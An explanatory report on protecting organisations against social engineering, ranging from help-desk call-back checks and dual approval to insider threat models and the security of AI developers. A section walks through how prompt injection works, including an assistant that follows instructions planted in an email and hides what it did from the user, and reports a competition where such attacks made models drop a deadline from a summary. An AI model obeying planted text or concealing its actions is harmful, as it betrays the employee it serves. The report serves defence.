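Email warnings don't protect against a phone call to the help desk. For each harmful action on its list, a company needs a control that still works when the employee believes the attacker. The case for the controls below is based on how they work and on incidents such as those at Clorox and Arup, not on trials that tested them.

| Action | Protection | How it can fail |
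|---|---|---|
| Logging in on a fake site | Phishing-resistant authentication | The help desk replaces the key, or malware uses a computer that is already logged in |
| Resetting an account | Call-back check, plus a waiting period for powerful accounts | The attacker has changed the number on file, or the agent makes an exception |
| Changing bank details or sending money | Call-back check and dual approval | The second approver relies on the first |
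| Installing software or granting access | Narrower, temporary permissions for administrators | An intruder waits until the administrator has the permission |

Phishing-resistant authentication works even if the employee suspects nothing. Its main weakness is the process for replacing lost keys. Giving each employee a spare key reduces the number of resets, which makes it easier to be strict about the rest.

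PhishingBox, a company that sells phishing simulations, recommends call-back checks for payment changes and an internal channel for help desk requests. An attacker may already have changed the phone number on file, so an employer should also delay any change of number and call the old one until the delay ends.

A waiting period gives the real account owner time to notice a reset and object, but it is expensive to apply to everyone. In the invented company from the ranking example, half of the fraudulent resets took effect, and the help desk's expected loss was $600,000 a year. Suppose a one-day wait and a message to the owner cut that share to 10%, saving $480,000 a year. If the company handles 5,000 resets a year and each locked-out employee loses a day's work worth $300, the wait would cost $1.5 million a year. Applying it only to the 200 resets a year on accounts that can send money, manage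 other accounts or open many records would cost $60,000. This would keep most of the saving if most of the harm comes from those accounts.

Dual approval depends on the second person checking the request independently. Suppose an approver stops 80% of fraudulent payments when they examine the request, but half the time they assume the first employee has already checked it. Dual approval then stops only 40%, unless the approver has to contact the supposed source every time. A fraudster can also get around a limit on single transfers by asking for several smaller ones, so the company also needs a daily limit on the total sent to a new account.

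Most administrators don't need all their permissions all the time. If one needs full control for two hours in a 40-hour week, switching it off for the rest of the week means that an intruder who arrives at a random working hour has a 5% chance of finding it on. Because an intruder can also wait for those two hours, each use should require the administrator's hardware key again and alert a colleague. Splitting the permissions, so that nobody can both create an account and give it access to everything, limits the damage even if the intruder waits.

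All of these checks take time. At 60 resets a day, a three-minute call-back adds three hours of work. If a company doesn't add staff hours to cover it, queues will grow and agents will have a reason to skip the check. If the company can't staff call-backs for every reset, it is better to require them for fewer accounts and always enforce them than to require them for all accounts and have agents skip them when busy.

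Executives weaken these controls when they ask for exceptions. If an executive can waive a check by phone, anyone who sounds like the executive can too, so staff should confirm every waiver with a call-back. Each exception should also have an end date, and many can be avoided, for example by giving a director who travels a spare security key.

### Live deepfake detection

Some companies are buying software that monitors calls as they happen. *Social Engineering Detection Moves Into the Live Conversation* (Townsend, 2026) links this trend to the lack of evidence that awareness training works against social engineering. The software can look for signs of an artificial voice or face, or of manipulation in what the caller says.

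A voice detector would have to be extremely accurate to be useful on its own. Suppose a finance department takes 2,000 calls a month, one of which uses a cloned voice, and a detector catches 90% of clones and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls. It would raise about 20 false alarms for each correct one, and employees would soon ignore it. It would also raise no alarm when a human impostor calls, as happened at Odido, and an employee might take that as proof that the caller is genuine.

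Software that follows the conversation can in principle catch human impostors too. *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (2026) tests whether software can predict during a call that the caller is about to exploit the victim. In one example, a caller posing as a customer service agent offers a coupon, sends a link to an app, and then asks for a small payment. One of the risk scores reaches 0.99 when the link is sent, early enough for a warning. In another, the caller immediately demands a ransom for a kidnapped son, and the same score is 0.00.

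Both examples are frauds against private individuals, but the second shows a problem a help desk would also face. A fraudulent caller can ask for a password reset in the first sentence, as nearly every genuine caller does, so the software has no gradual build-up to recognize.

A call-back check works whether the voice is cloned, imitated or unfamiliar, and it takes only a few minutes. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* argues that companies can no longer accept a familiar voice or face without further verification. Deepfake detection could still help, for instance by triggering a call-back for a request that normally wouldn't need one, but it should never be a reason to skip the check.

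### How many people a comparison needs

A company that wants to know whether a protection works has to choose between comparing groups of people and testing a procedure. Comparing people takes large groups. To detect a difference between two click or login rates, p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of people needed in each group is:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from accepting a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists (5% significance) and requiring an 80% chance of detecting a difference that does exist (80% power), both of which are common choices.

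In the hospital's first simulation, the login interaction rate was 23.3% in administration and IT and 29.0% in nursing. Detecting a difference of that size takes about 930 people per group. With two teams of 30, an organization could reliably detect only a difference of more than 30 percentage points. If seven people in a team of 30 click, the measured rate is 23%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 12% to 41%.

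Few companies can tell whether their own training works because, by the same formula, a single simulation would need about 6,000 people per group to detect a benefit as small as the 1.7 points in San Diego. The hospital system there detected it with fewer untrained people by repeating the simulation for eight months.

### Test the procedure

A team of 30 can still find out whether its procedure works, because some questions need only one test. If an authorized tester can release a payment with one approval, or register a text-message login on an administrator's account, the company has found a fault that applies to everyone.

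Checking whether people reliably follow a rule takes many tests. If a help desk handles 20 test requests correctly, its true failure rate could still be as high as 14%. With 60 correct responses, the limit falls to about 5%. Even one failure is useful, because the company can find out why the agent skipped the check. Tests should cover nights and busy periods, and should include requests made in an executive's name, with the executive's consent. A desk that rejected every request would pass every fraud test, so the company should also count how many genuine employees fail the identity check.

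Few companies seem to test their staff with simulated phone calls. Verizon's team "struggled to find companies" that run voice simulations, according to Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, a vendor's announcement. Verizon (2026) found that phishing simulations by voice or text message had a median click rate 40% higher than email simulations. The rates were 2% and 1.4%, according to the same announcement. The 2% combines calls with text messages, so a company has to run its own test to learn how often its help desk would reset an account for an impostor.

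Tests should also record the time to the first report. In the study by Rozema and Davis, the median report came 21 minutes after the email. For 9 of the 17 emails that received both clicks and reports, the first report came before the first click. That is about what would happen by chance, because nearly as many people reported (9.6%) as clicked (10.4%). If reporting rose to 20% and clicking stayed the same, a report would come first about two thirds of the time, assuming both groups respond equally quickly. When a report did come first, it was typically about 30 minutes ahead of the first click, so the security team would need to delete the remaining copies quickly or automatically. For calls, tests should record the time between one agent becoming suspicious and a warning reaching the whole desk.

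### The distress that tests cause

Simulations can upset the people who fail them. After the hospital's first simulation, the researchers asked those who had used the fake login page how they felt, and 530 of about 1,840 replied. Of these, 60% were at least moderately scared, 41% were ashamed and 25% felt hostile. The survey asked only about negative emotions, and people who replied may have been more upset than the rest. But even if nobody else was that scared, about 320 people were, or 17% of those who had used the page.

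Staff who are afraid or ashamed may hesitate to report a real mistake, so their distress matters for security as well as for their welfare. The hospital had promised anonymity and no professional consequences, but many people were still scared. Companies can avoid the cruelest stories, as the financial technology firm did when it excluded family emergencies. Testing a procedure may also be easier on people if the company treats a failure as a fault in the rule or the staffing. In a team of 30, colleagues may guess who took the test call, so the manager should say in advance that nobody will be punished.

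### A few roles or everyone

Controls that take time at every use, such as waiting periods, second approvers and call-backs, are best reserved for people who can reset accounts, send money or manage systems. A sales team that had to call back every customer who emailed would lose business and prevent little harm.

Strong phishing warnings, phishing-resistant authentication and a simple way to report messages cost little per person and require little effort from employees, so they are better as a baseline for everyone. Suppose two hardware keys cost $60 per employee. Equipping the 50 most powerful people in a company of 1,000 would cost $3,000, and equipping everyone would cost $60,000. The extra $57,000 is worth spending if any ordinary account can open something valuable, such as a shared customer or patient database, because an attacker would otherwise need a password from only one of the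 other 950 employees.

New employees are another reason to have baseline protections for everyone. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, they made up less than 10% of the workforce during hiring periods but accounted for about 25% of successful simulated attacks, which means they fell for them at least three times as often as their colleagues. A company can't identify new employees by job because they work in every department, but it can give each of them a hardware key on their first day.

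A baseline also covers people whose importance the company has overlooked, such as the job-seeking engineer at Binance.

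## Set insider threat models and AI assistant permissions by role

The job-seeking engineer at Binance had legitimate access and apparently meant the company no harm. An insider threat model describes who could misuse their legitimate access, what they could do with it, and which signs might appear beforehand. A model built around resentful or greedy employees leaves out the deceived insider, an employee who unknowingly uses legitimate access for an attacker.

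### Why a model built around malice misses deceived staff

Official definitions of insider threats cover deceived employees. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* describes an insider as someone who may use authorized access to do harm "wittingly or unwittingly". The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021), from Carnegie Mellon University's CERT program, also includes people who cause harm unintentionally. NPSA reviewed the research literature and found that most definitions depend on access rather than malice.

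A company choosing warning signs for insider threats might use CERT's, which come from more than 3,000 cases in which a court convicted the insider or found them liable. A clerk who believed a fake chief executive seldom becomes a defendant, so the collection probably has few such cases. CERT's most frequently recorded stressor was losing a job (375 incidents), followed by resigning (245). The most common worrying behaviors were going to work for a competitor (89) and being disgruntled (57). There is no reason to expect any of these in an employee who is about to be deceived. They may not predict malice well either, because the counts leave out everyone who resigned and took nothing.

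CISA's own categories can also be misleading. CISA lists clicking a link in a phishing email as an accident, alongside sending a document to a mistyped address. But unlike the typo, the click is something an attacker is trying to cause. An attacker who fails can change the story and try again, so last year's rate of such clicks is a poor guide to next year's.

*Analysis of Unintentional Insider Threats Deriving from Social Engineering Exploits* (Greitzer, Strozer and colleagues, 2014) treats deceived insiders separately. Its definition of unintentional insiders includes people who knowingly break a rule without meaning harm, such as a guard who doesn't check every badge. A help desk agent who skips an identity check for a convincing caller is both deceived and careless. If the company records only the carelessness, it will discipline the agent without learning anything about the caller.

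### Deceived, recruited, coerced and falsely hired

An outsider can gain use of an employee's access in at least four ways. No trial compares the signs and protections below, so they are based mostly on how each method works.

| Insider | What the insider knows | Where a sign may appear | What helps | What does little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived | Believes the request is genuine | In the request, such as a new bank account | Call-back checks, phishing-resistant authentication, easy reporting | Looking for resentment |
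| Recruited | Helps knowingly, usually for money | In access to records the job doesn't require | Narrow permissions, dual approval | Phishing training |
| Coerced | Helps knowingly, under threat | In the same places, or in a request for help | A confidential contact, dual approval | Threats of punishment |
| Falsely hired | Took the job under a false identity | In documents, delivery addresses or remote-control software | Identity checks, limited access at first | Hardware keys |

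CISA calls the recruited insider "collusive" and treats collusion as a kind of malice. Its list has no category for coercion, although the word "wittingly" covers people who are coerced. Someone acting under threat may want to be stopped, so a confidential contact who can promise help is more useful than a warning about dismissal. False applicants count as insiders as soon as they have access, whatever name they used to get it.

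A call-back check protects a deceived clerk, but a recruited clerk can falsely claim to have made the call. Having a second employee make the call guards against both deception and recruitment, unless the outsider has recruited that employee too.

The same person can also move from one row to another. For example, an attacker might deceive an engineer with a fake job interview, then threaten to tell the employer about the job search. An engineer who expects to be fired has a reason to obey. Malicious insiders also deceive their colleagues, and CERT counted social engineering among the methods in 35 sabotage incidents.

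### The assistant as a second holder of access

An AI assistant that can open a clerk's mailbox and payment system shares the clerk's access. CISA updated its insider threat guide in September 2026, and according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive people. The guide doesn't deal with assistants that have an employee's access. Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust argues in Security Magazine that AI agents with delegated privileges are insiders as well. A company's list of who can complete each harmful action needs to include the assistant, whether or not the company calls it an insider.

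An outsider can misuse that access through prompt injection, which means planting text in material the assistant reads so that it follows the outsider's instructions. It works like this:

1. The outsider puts an instruction into an email, document or web page that the assistant is likely to read.
2. The employee asks the assistant for something ordinary, such as a summary of the morning's mail.
3. The assistant's language model processes the request and the planted text together, and has no fully reliable way to tell an instruction from information.
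4. If the attack works, the assistant carries out the planted instruction with the employee's permissions.
5. The assistant gives the employee a normal-looking answer that leaves out what it did.

The employee never has to believe anything or even open the email, so a careful employee is no protection.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition, with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 participants attacked 13 AI models in 41 simulated tasks involving office tools, programming or operating a computer screen. In one task, a user asks the AI for any urgent emails, and a fake marketing email contains an instruction to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack works, the user gets a normal-looking summary and misses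 the deadline.

Participants made 271,588 attempts, and 8,648 succeeded (3.2%). Some attempts succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 600 for a 95% chance of at least one success against Claude Opus 4.5, and 34 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates don't carry over directly to an office. Participants could read the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues regard the results as an upper bound. But in nearly all the tasks, an attack that did the damage still counted as a failure if it wasn't hidden from the user. Several authors work for companies whose models were tested, but participants didn't know which model they were attacking.

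Attackers may also need fewer attempts against the company than these figures suggest. If the assistant is a commercial product, attackers can practice on their own copy and send only the messages that worked. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 tasks and on several families of models. A message that works on one employee's assistant will therefore probably work on many others, and the losses may all come on the same day.

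### What three assistants should be allowed to do

An AI assistant is most dangerous when it can read text from strangers, open confidential records, and send information out. The programmer Simon Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Removing any one of these abilities prevents attackers from stealing records this way, but which one a company can remove depends on the employee's role.

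| Employee | What the assistant may read | What it may do alone | What a person must confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesperson | The employee's mail and calendar, and records of the employee's own customers | Summarize mail and draft replies | Sending any message, exporting customer records |
| Payments clerk | Invoices, orders and the supplier file | Match invoices to orders and flag changed bank details | Changing bank details, releasing any payment |
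| Help desk agent | Tickets and repair guides | Sort tickets and suggest a fix | Resets, new login devices, changed contact details |

A salesperson's AI assistant has to read mail from strangers and look up customers, so the company should restrict what it can send. Requiring the salesperson to press "Send" adds little work, because they would normally read the draft anyway.

In the invented company from the ranking example, 300 salespeople face a total of 1,200 attempts a year, and each mistake that takes effect costs $50,000. Suppose each of those messages also contains a planted instruction that works 0.5% of the time, and the assistant can send out customer records on its own. The expected loss is then $300,000 a year, more than the $168,000 the company loses through the salespeople's own mistakes. If requiring confirmation stops nine out of ten of these attempts, the loss falls to $30,000.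 At a success rate of 8.5%, the loss would be $5.1 million without confirmation and $510,000 with it, so the choice of model also matters.

A payments clerk's assistant can save time by comparing invoices with orders, but it can also undermine dual approval. If both approvers rely on its summary of an invoice, one planted instruction can mislead both. The confirmation screen should therefore take the amount and account number directly from the payment system, and the approvers should take the phone number for a call-back from the supplier file, which the assistant should not be able to edit.

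The help desk assistant is unusual because the person asking for help may write the text it reads. A planted sentence in a ticket could lead it to report that the caller has already passed the identity check. The human agent should record the check in a separate system that the assistant can't change. The assistant also doesn't need to see the answers to identity questions, and it might reveal them if it did.

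Confirmation can't prevent harm from what a summary leaves out, as in the competition's email example, because the user doesn't know about the omission. A salesperson with contract deadlines should keep them in a calendar the assistant can't edit, and anyone who relies on summaries should still look through the list of senders.

### When the AI system is the help desk

Some companies let an AI system restore access to accounts without a human agent. Meta used one for locked-out Instagram users. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a user could ask the system to email a password reset link. The system was supposed to check that the address matched the one on file, but because of a bug, it also sent links to addresses that had never belonged to the account.

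Attackers stole Instagram accounts simply by asking Meta's AI tool for access. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, dates the first thefts to around April 17, and Meta discovered them on May 31. Meta said 20,225 people were potentially affected, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse*. This is an upper limit, because some of those who reset a password may have been the real owners.

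Meta says that the AI tool worked as intended and that the fault was in separate code, although news reports describe the attackers as tricking a chatbot. If Meta is right, this was not prompt injection, and a model that was harder to deceive would have made no difference. The system needed ordinary code to block sending a link to an unknown address, regardless of what was said in the chat.

The thefts averaged up to 460 a day over the 44 days. If each human help desk agent handled 20 resets a day, it would have taken 23 agents making the same mistake all day to match that number, and one of them might have noticed how many customers had new email addresses. Automation also made the fault quick to stop because Meta could disable the tool, and it did so and canceled the outstanding links on the day it found the problem. Even someone with the new password couldn't get into accounts with two-factor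 authentication, which requires a second proof of identity.

A company that automates account recovery for its own staff could let the system send a link to an address or phone number that is already on file and hasn't changed recently. Requests to use a new address or replace a hardware key should go to a person who follows the usual checks. An alert for a sudden rise in resets would limit the damage from an unnoticed bug.

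### What AI providers can stop

AI companies also try to stop people from using their models to write phishing emails. A model can refuse the request, and the provider can look for suspicious patterns across many requests and close the account.

Having AI models refuse to write phishing emails has limited value because a phishing email can have the same wording as an honest one. Whether a conference invitation is phishing depends on who sends it and where the link leads, and the model has no access to either. The 2024 safeguards on leading commercial models did not stop Heiding and colleagues from producing phishing emails with those models.

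Looking at whole accounts can reveal more. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them, and that it had banned the accounts involved. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024 for breaking its rules, including some that ran scams. These reports show that providers catch some misuse, but not what share, because nobody knows how much went unnoticed.

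A false identity can deceive an AI model, just as it can deceive a help desk agent. In November 2025, Anthropic described a spying campaign against about 30 organizations in which the attackers told its model that it was doing defensive tests for a legitimate security company.

No provider can watch an attacker who runs a downloaded model on their own computer, and the Braunschweig emails came from such models. Suppose providers block 80% of the phishing that attackers try to write on their services, but three quarters of the blocked attempts move to a downloaded model that works as well. The total falls by only 20%. Safeguards still hinder attackers who can't set up a model themselves, and providers' records can help the police, but a company shouldn't lower its estimate of attempts because of either.

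Providers can do more against prompt injection because the company, not the attacker, chooses the model that reads the email. Running another model at home doesn't help the attacker get past that one. A buyer should ask for recent test results on the version it will use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from the AI company Reflection, says the competition has continued with new rounds through August 2026. It also describes a separate contest with prizes for attacks on agent software already in commercial use, and those results should be closer to what a buyer will face.

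### Monitoring without suspicion

A help desk agent or payments clerk could fairly object to extra checks on their role, because the company would record more of their work than a colleague's even though they have done nothing wrong.

That objection is fair for some monitoring. CERT's list of common stresses includes new financial problems, which appeared in 33 incidents. Checking the finances of all payroll staff for such problems would intrude on many honest people and reveal little about which of them an impostor might deceive. The useful signs of deception are in the transaction, so the company can log resets, changed bank details, exports and the assistant's actions without reading private messages or judging anyone's mood.

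European data protection law requires similar restraint. Gardner and colleagues describe its principles for insider threat programs, including collecting only necessary data and using it only for the stated purpose. By that standard, a manager shouldn't use a log of identity checks to rank agents by speed. Infosecurity Magazine's *New CISA Guidance Targets Insider Threat Risks* reports that CISA wants legal and human resources staff to take part in these programs. Those staff are well placed to enforce such limits.

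Heavy monitoring can also work against security. Mika Aalto, who runs the training company Hoxhunt, told SecureWorld that "fear-based monitoring" has failed to change behavior. Hoxhunt sells an alternative, but the CERT guide reports that insider misbehavior is less common where employees feel supported by their organization. This is only a correlation, and supportive employers may differ in other ways.

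A company can avoid punishing people for their job by tying each rule to an action rather than a job title. For example, anyone who releases a payment needs a second approver, whether they are a clerk or the finance director. The company should also let employees see the log of their own actions. After a fraud, that log can clear an employee who followed the procedure.

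## Apply the method inside an AI developer

A company that develops AI has a payroll, a help desk and a sales team like any other, and attackers can steal from it in the same ways. It also holds information that a competitor or a foreign government might want to copy. That kind of theft can't be undone, whereas a bank can sometimes freeze a fraudulent payment.

### What an attacker would want

The most obvious target is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and can remove its safeguards. An attacker might also want the company's training methods, access to unreleased models, customer data, or safety findings, such as a way around a model's safeguards that nobody has fixed yet.

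Different jobs lead to each of these. Cluster engineers run the thousands of linked computers that train and operate the models. Identity engineers run the login system, which determines what each account can open. Outside evaluators are independent testers who examine a model for the developer. Developers don't publish their permissions, so this list is based on what the jobs normally involve:

| Target | Jobs that work with it | Jobs that can open a way to it |
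|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Cluster engineers, some researchers | Identity engineers, help desk |
| Training methods | Researchers, executives | Help desk, recruiters |
| Unreleased models | Researchers, product engineers, outside evaluators | Identity engineers, help desk |
| Customer data | Support staff, contractors, some engineers | Identity engineers, sales staff |
| Safety findings | Safety researchers, policy staff, outside evaluators | Executive assistants, help desk |

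The right-hand column is easy to overlook. For example, a recruiter may never see training code but can hire a fraudulent applicant who will have access to it.

Weights are easier to guard than training methods because they are large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. If the computers that hold it can send out only one megabyte per second, copying it takes 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice. A training method may fit in a single message or a sentence someone says in a meeting.

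### Phishing in the developers' names

The best recent evidence of social engineering in this field concerns people outside the AI companies. *Hallucinating Credibility* (2026), by the security company Proofpoint, describes a China-aligned group, TA419, that impersonated economists and AI experts to steal logins. *China-Linked Hackers Impersonate AI Experts to Target US Policy* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the targets included AI policy specialists at US think tanks, universities and law firms. In February 2026 the group posed as a senior Anthropic employee to contact a think-tank analyst. In July it posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House science official.

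The first email invited the target to join an invented advisory committee or help with a Senate report on export controls, and contained nothing harmful. Anyone who replied got a link to a fake login page. The page passed the password and verification code to Microsoft and kept the resulting login session for the attackers, so a code from a phone gave no protection. Proofpoint recommends using phishing-resistant authentication and checking unexpected invitations through a separate channel.

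One target, Alex Engler, did check who had sent the email from "Parker". Engler, a former White House official who runs a university policy center, told Reuters that the email felt slightly off. Engler asked others in the field and learned that the sender was an impostor, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026). Neither news report says whether other targets gave up their passwords.

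The campaign had fewer than 10 targets. Heiding and colleagues needed 34 minutes per target to research and write emails by hand. At that rate, ten targets take less than six hours, so a government-backed group would hardly need AI to make this worthwhile. Neither news report mentions AI-written emails. Proofpoint thinks the group wanted to learn about US policymaking as well as steal technology.

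An AI company's own policy staff write to the same think tanks and officials, so an invitation like this would look normal to them too. The security of their outside contacts also matters, because an analyst's mailbox may contain drafts the company shared in confidence. A developer can give those contacts a phone number or address where they can confirm that a message came from its staff.

An older campaign targeted people closer to the inside of a laboratory. Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) reports that in May 2024 a Chinese-speaking group sent an AI-themed email carrying malware to fewer than ten people tied to one leading US AI organization. The report doesn't give their jobs. Even so few targets can be enough, since the attackers may need only one person to comply.

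Attackers also impersonate AI developers to deceive their customers. Microsoft's *AI brands as bait* (2026) describes phishing emails that claimed to come from Anthropic and were sent to people at more than 2,000 organizations over three days in April 2026. The emails told recipients that their accounts had broken the rules for using Anthropic's model Claude and that they had to act at once. Anthropic's staff could not have stopped this by being more careful, so it has little bearing on how to rank their jobs. However, customer data can still leak through a customer's mistake.

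### Two break-ins without a deceived employee

In 2026, security researchers got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither case is evidence that either company's employees are easy to deceive, though both led to headlines about how vulnerable AI developers are.

The OpenAI case is the better documented, because the researchers who carried out the attack published a timeline. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) explains how they and their security company, Hacktron, combined two faults on 25 July. One was in image-processing software on OpenAI's public help forum, and the other was in the setup of OpenAI's login service. Together, the faults let the researchers take over several employees' ChatGPT accounts. Logging in to their own company's forum was enough to expose the employees, so they didn't have to believe a false story. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14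 hours after the first report.

The case shows how much an attacker could access through one employee's account. The researchers used an employee's access to Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to propose a harmless change to the company's internal code. An attacker who phished the same employee would presumably have reached the same code through the assistant. People can also connect Codex accounts to Slack and email.

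A security startup called Cathedral used AI agents to find a way into Anthropic through other companies' business software. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents exploited tools for administration, sales, HR and IT. The published accounts describe software flaws and don't mention any employee being deceived. According to Cathedral, the agents reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

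The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was. Anthropic confirms that Cathedral entered a limited set of systems, but says Cathedral never reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights. It says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. It also accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications and of not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to the minimum. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the Washington Post that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to a supplier's, so the 12 hours may not cover the whole effort.

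Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the newspaper. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), he concluded that the researchers had found a major problem and that Anthropic could have done better, although managing outside software is hard for every company.

Training Anthropic's staff to recognize impostors would not have prevented this, but a thief could use the same data to make later deception easier. Someone who knows an engineer's salary can pose as a recruiter and offer a believable raise. Meeting transcripts contain the kind of internal terminology that convinced the employee at Odido. An AI developer's list of vulnerable roles should therefore include the people who approve and connect outside software, even if they work in sales or HR and never work with a model.

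### The recorder in the conference room

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October. Prosecutors allege that the engineer hid the device about two days before staff found it, and that security staff later found a similar one in the engineer's bag, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026). РИА Новости's *Подозреваемый в прослушке офиса OpenAI в США не признает себя виновным* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the engineer has pleaded not guilty.

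If the charges are true, the engineer was an insider who acted knowingly. Nobody alleges that an outsider deceived the engineer, so the case is not evidence of susceptibility to social engineering, and phishing-resistant logins or call-back checks would have made no difference.

The allegations still bear on which jobs give access to what. According to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*, the accused worked on a product team and allegedly aimed to capture confidential talk about OpenAI's technology. Prosecutors say the engineer entered the room without authority and had used a productivity tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and calendars. A list based on computer permissions would have missed this. The company would also have to ask who can enter the rooms where executives discuss training methods, and who can see when they meet. An impostor could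 collect the same details by phoning a receptionist or an executive assistant.

### Security levels and what developers promise

Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report from the research organization RAND, gave developers a common scale for protecting weights. It defines five levels by the attacker that each should stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professional hackers looking for an easy opportunity.
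3. Criminal groups and insiders.
4. Ordinary operations by the most capable government agencies.
5. Those agencies' top-priority operations.

The scale ranks attackers by skill and resources, but social engineering can make up for a lack of both. A criminal who can't break a developer's encryption may still persuade its help desk to reset a researcher's account. A developer that wants to claim a level on the scale therefore has to test its account recovery as well as its software.

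Google DeepMind built these levels into its Frontier Safety Framework. The 2025 versions recommended level 2 for a model that could greatly help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, and levels 3 and 4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 described the company's protections more generally, including access controls, limits on outgoing data, monitoring and an insider-risk program.

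Anthropic introduced a stricter standard, ASL-3, with its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company required two people to approve access to the model's weights and limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. The standard did not aim to stop sophisticated insiders, broadly meaning employees who already had access to those systems or could request it. This exclusion matters most when staff are recruited or coerced. Dual approval should still help when an outsider deceives one well-meaning engineer. Developers revise their standards often, so the current version may differ.

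Dual approval protects less when more people can give it. Suppose an attacker needs to deceive any two of the engineers who can approve a request, contacts all of them, and has a 5% chance of deceiving each one. With five engineers, the chance of deceiving at least two is about 2%. With 40, it is 60%. This calculation is too pessimistic because it assumes that nobody raises the alarm, but it supports one of the RAND report's main recommendations, to reduce the number of people who can access the weights. Developers seldom publish that number, so outsiders can't judge how strong a dual-approval rule is.

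On 24 November 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles that involve watching its own staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the report. OpenAI keeps its private meeting rooms apart from its public ones. Other Meta staff can't enter the Superintelligence Lab's building, and even senior vice presidents need approval to visit.

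Anthropic told the FT that it vets staff strictly, controls access and monitors insider risk. In the filing for its stock market listing, the company says that people "seeking employment under false identities" have targeted it, and warns that governments or competitors could pressure employees after they join. People with an intelligence background may be good at spotting recruitment by a foreign government, but the FT report gives no evidence about results, and these experts add little protection against a caller who claims to have lost a phone and asks for a password reset.

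### A ranking of laboratory jobs

No public study measures how susceptibility to social engineering varies between jobs at an AI developer. Studies of hospitals, universities and banks can't substitute for one, because their rankings of jobs changed depending on which email was used. A ranking of these jobs therefore has to start from what each job has access to and the consequences of a compromise, and it remains an inference until someone tests it.

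The table below gives the chance that an attacker who has just deceived one person in a given job goes on to obtain each target. Losing the weights costs the company $1 billion, training methods $200 million, customer data $100 million, and unreleased models and safety findings together $20 million. All the numbers, here and in the table, are invented.

| Job of the deceived person | Weights | Training methods | Customer data | Unreleased models and safety findings | Expected harm |
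|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity engineer | 2% | 10% | 10% | 20% | $54 million |
| Cluster engineer | 2% | 5% | 5% | 10% | $37 million |
| Researcher | 0.5% | 10% | 0% | 20% | $29 million |
| Help desk agent | 0.5% | 8% | 5% | 10% | $28 million |
| Executive | 0% | 8% | 1% | 25% | $22 million |
| Recruiter | 0.1% | 3% | 1% | 5% | $9 million |
| Outside evaluator | 0% | 1% | 0% | 30% | $8 million |
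| Support contractor | 0% | 0% | 5% | 0% | $5 million |
| Policy employee | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 10% | $3 million |

The researcher's figure, for example, is 0.5% of $1 billion, plus 10% of $200 million, plus 20% of $20 million. Identity engineers rank first because their accounts can give access to other people's. The help desk agent ranks level with the researcher for a similar reason, although few people would consider the two jobs equally sensitive.

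The ranking depends heavily on the value of the weights. If the developer publishes its weights, stealing them does no harm, and cluster engineers fall from second place to fifth. If losing the weights would cost $10 billion, the figures for identity and cluster engineers rise to $234 million and $217 million, about three times the figure for researchers. A developer should agree on the value of its weights before debating whether recruiters rank above evaluators.

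Better data on how often each job is targeted could also change the ranking. An identity engineer's mistake does 18 times as much damage as a policy employee's. If policy staff were attacked 20 times as often and were equally likely to comply, they would be the larger risk per person. This is plausible because the published phishing campaigns targeted policy experts, and nobody has reported one against identity engineers. But Proofpoint sees mainly email, and a call to an engineer might never become public, so an AI developer needs its own count of attempts for each job.

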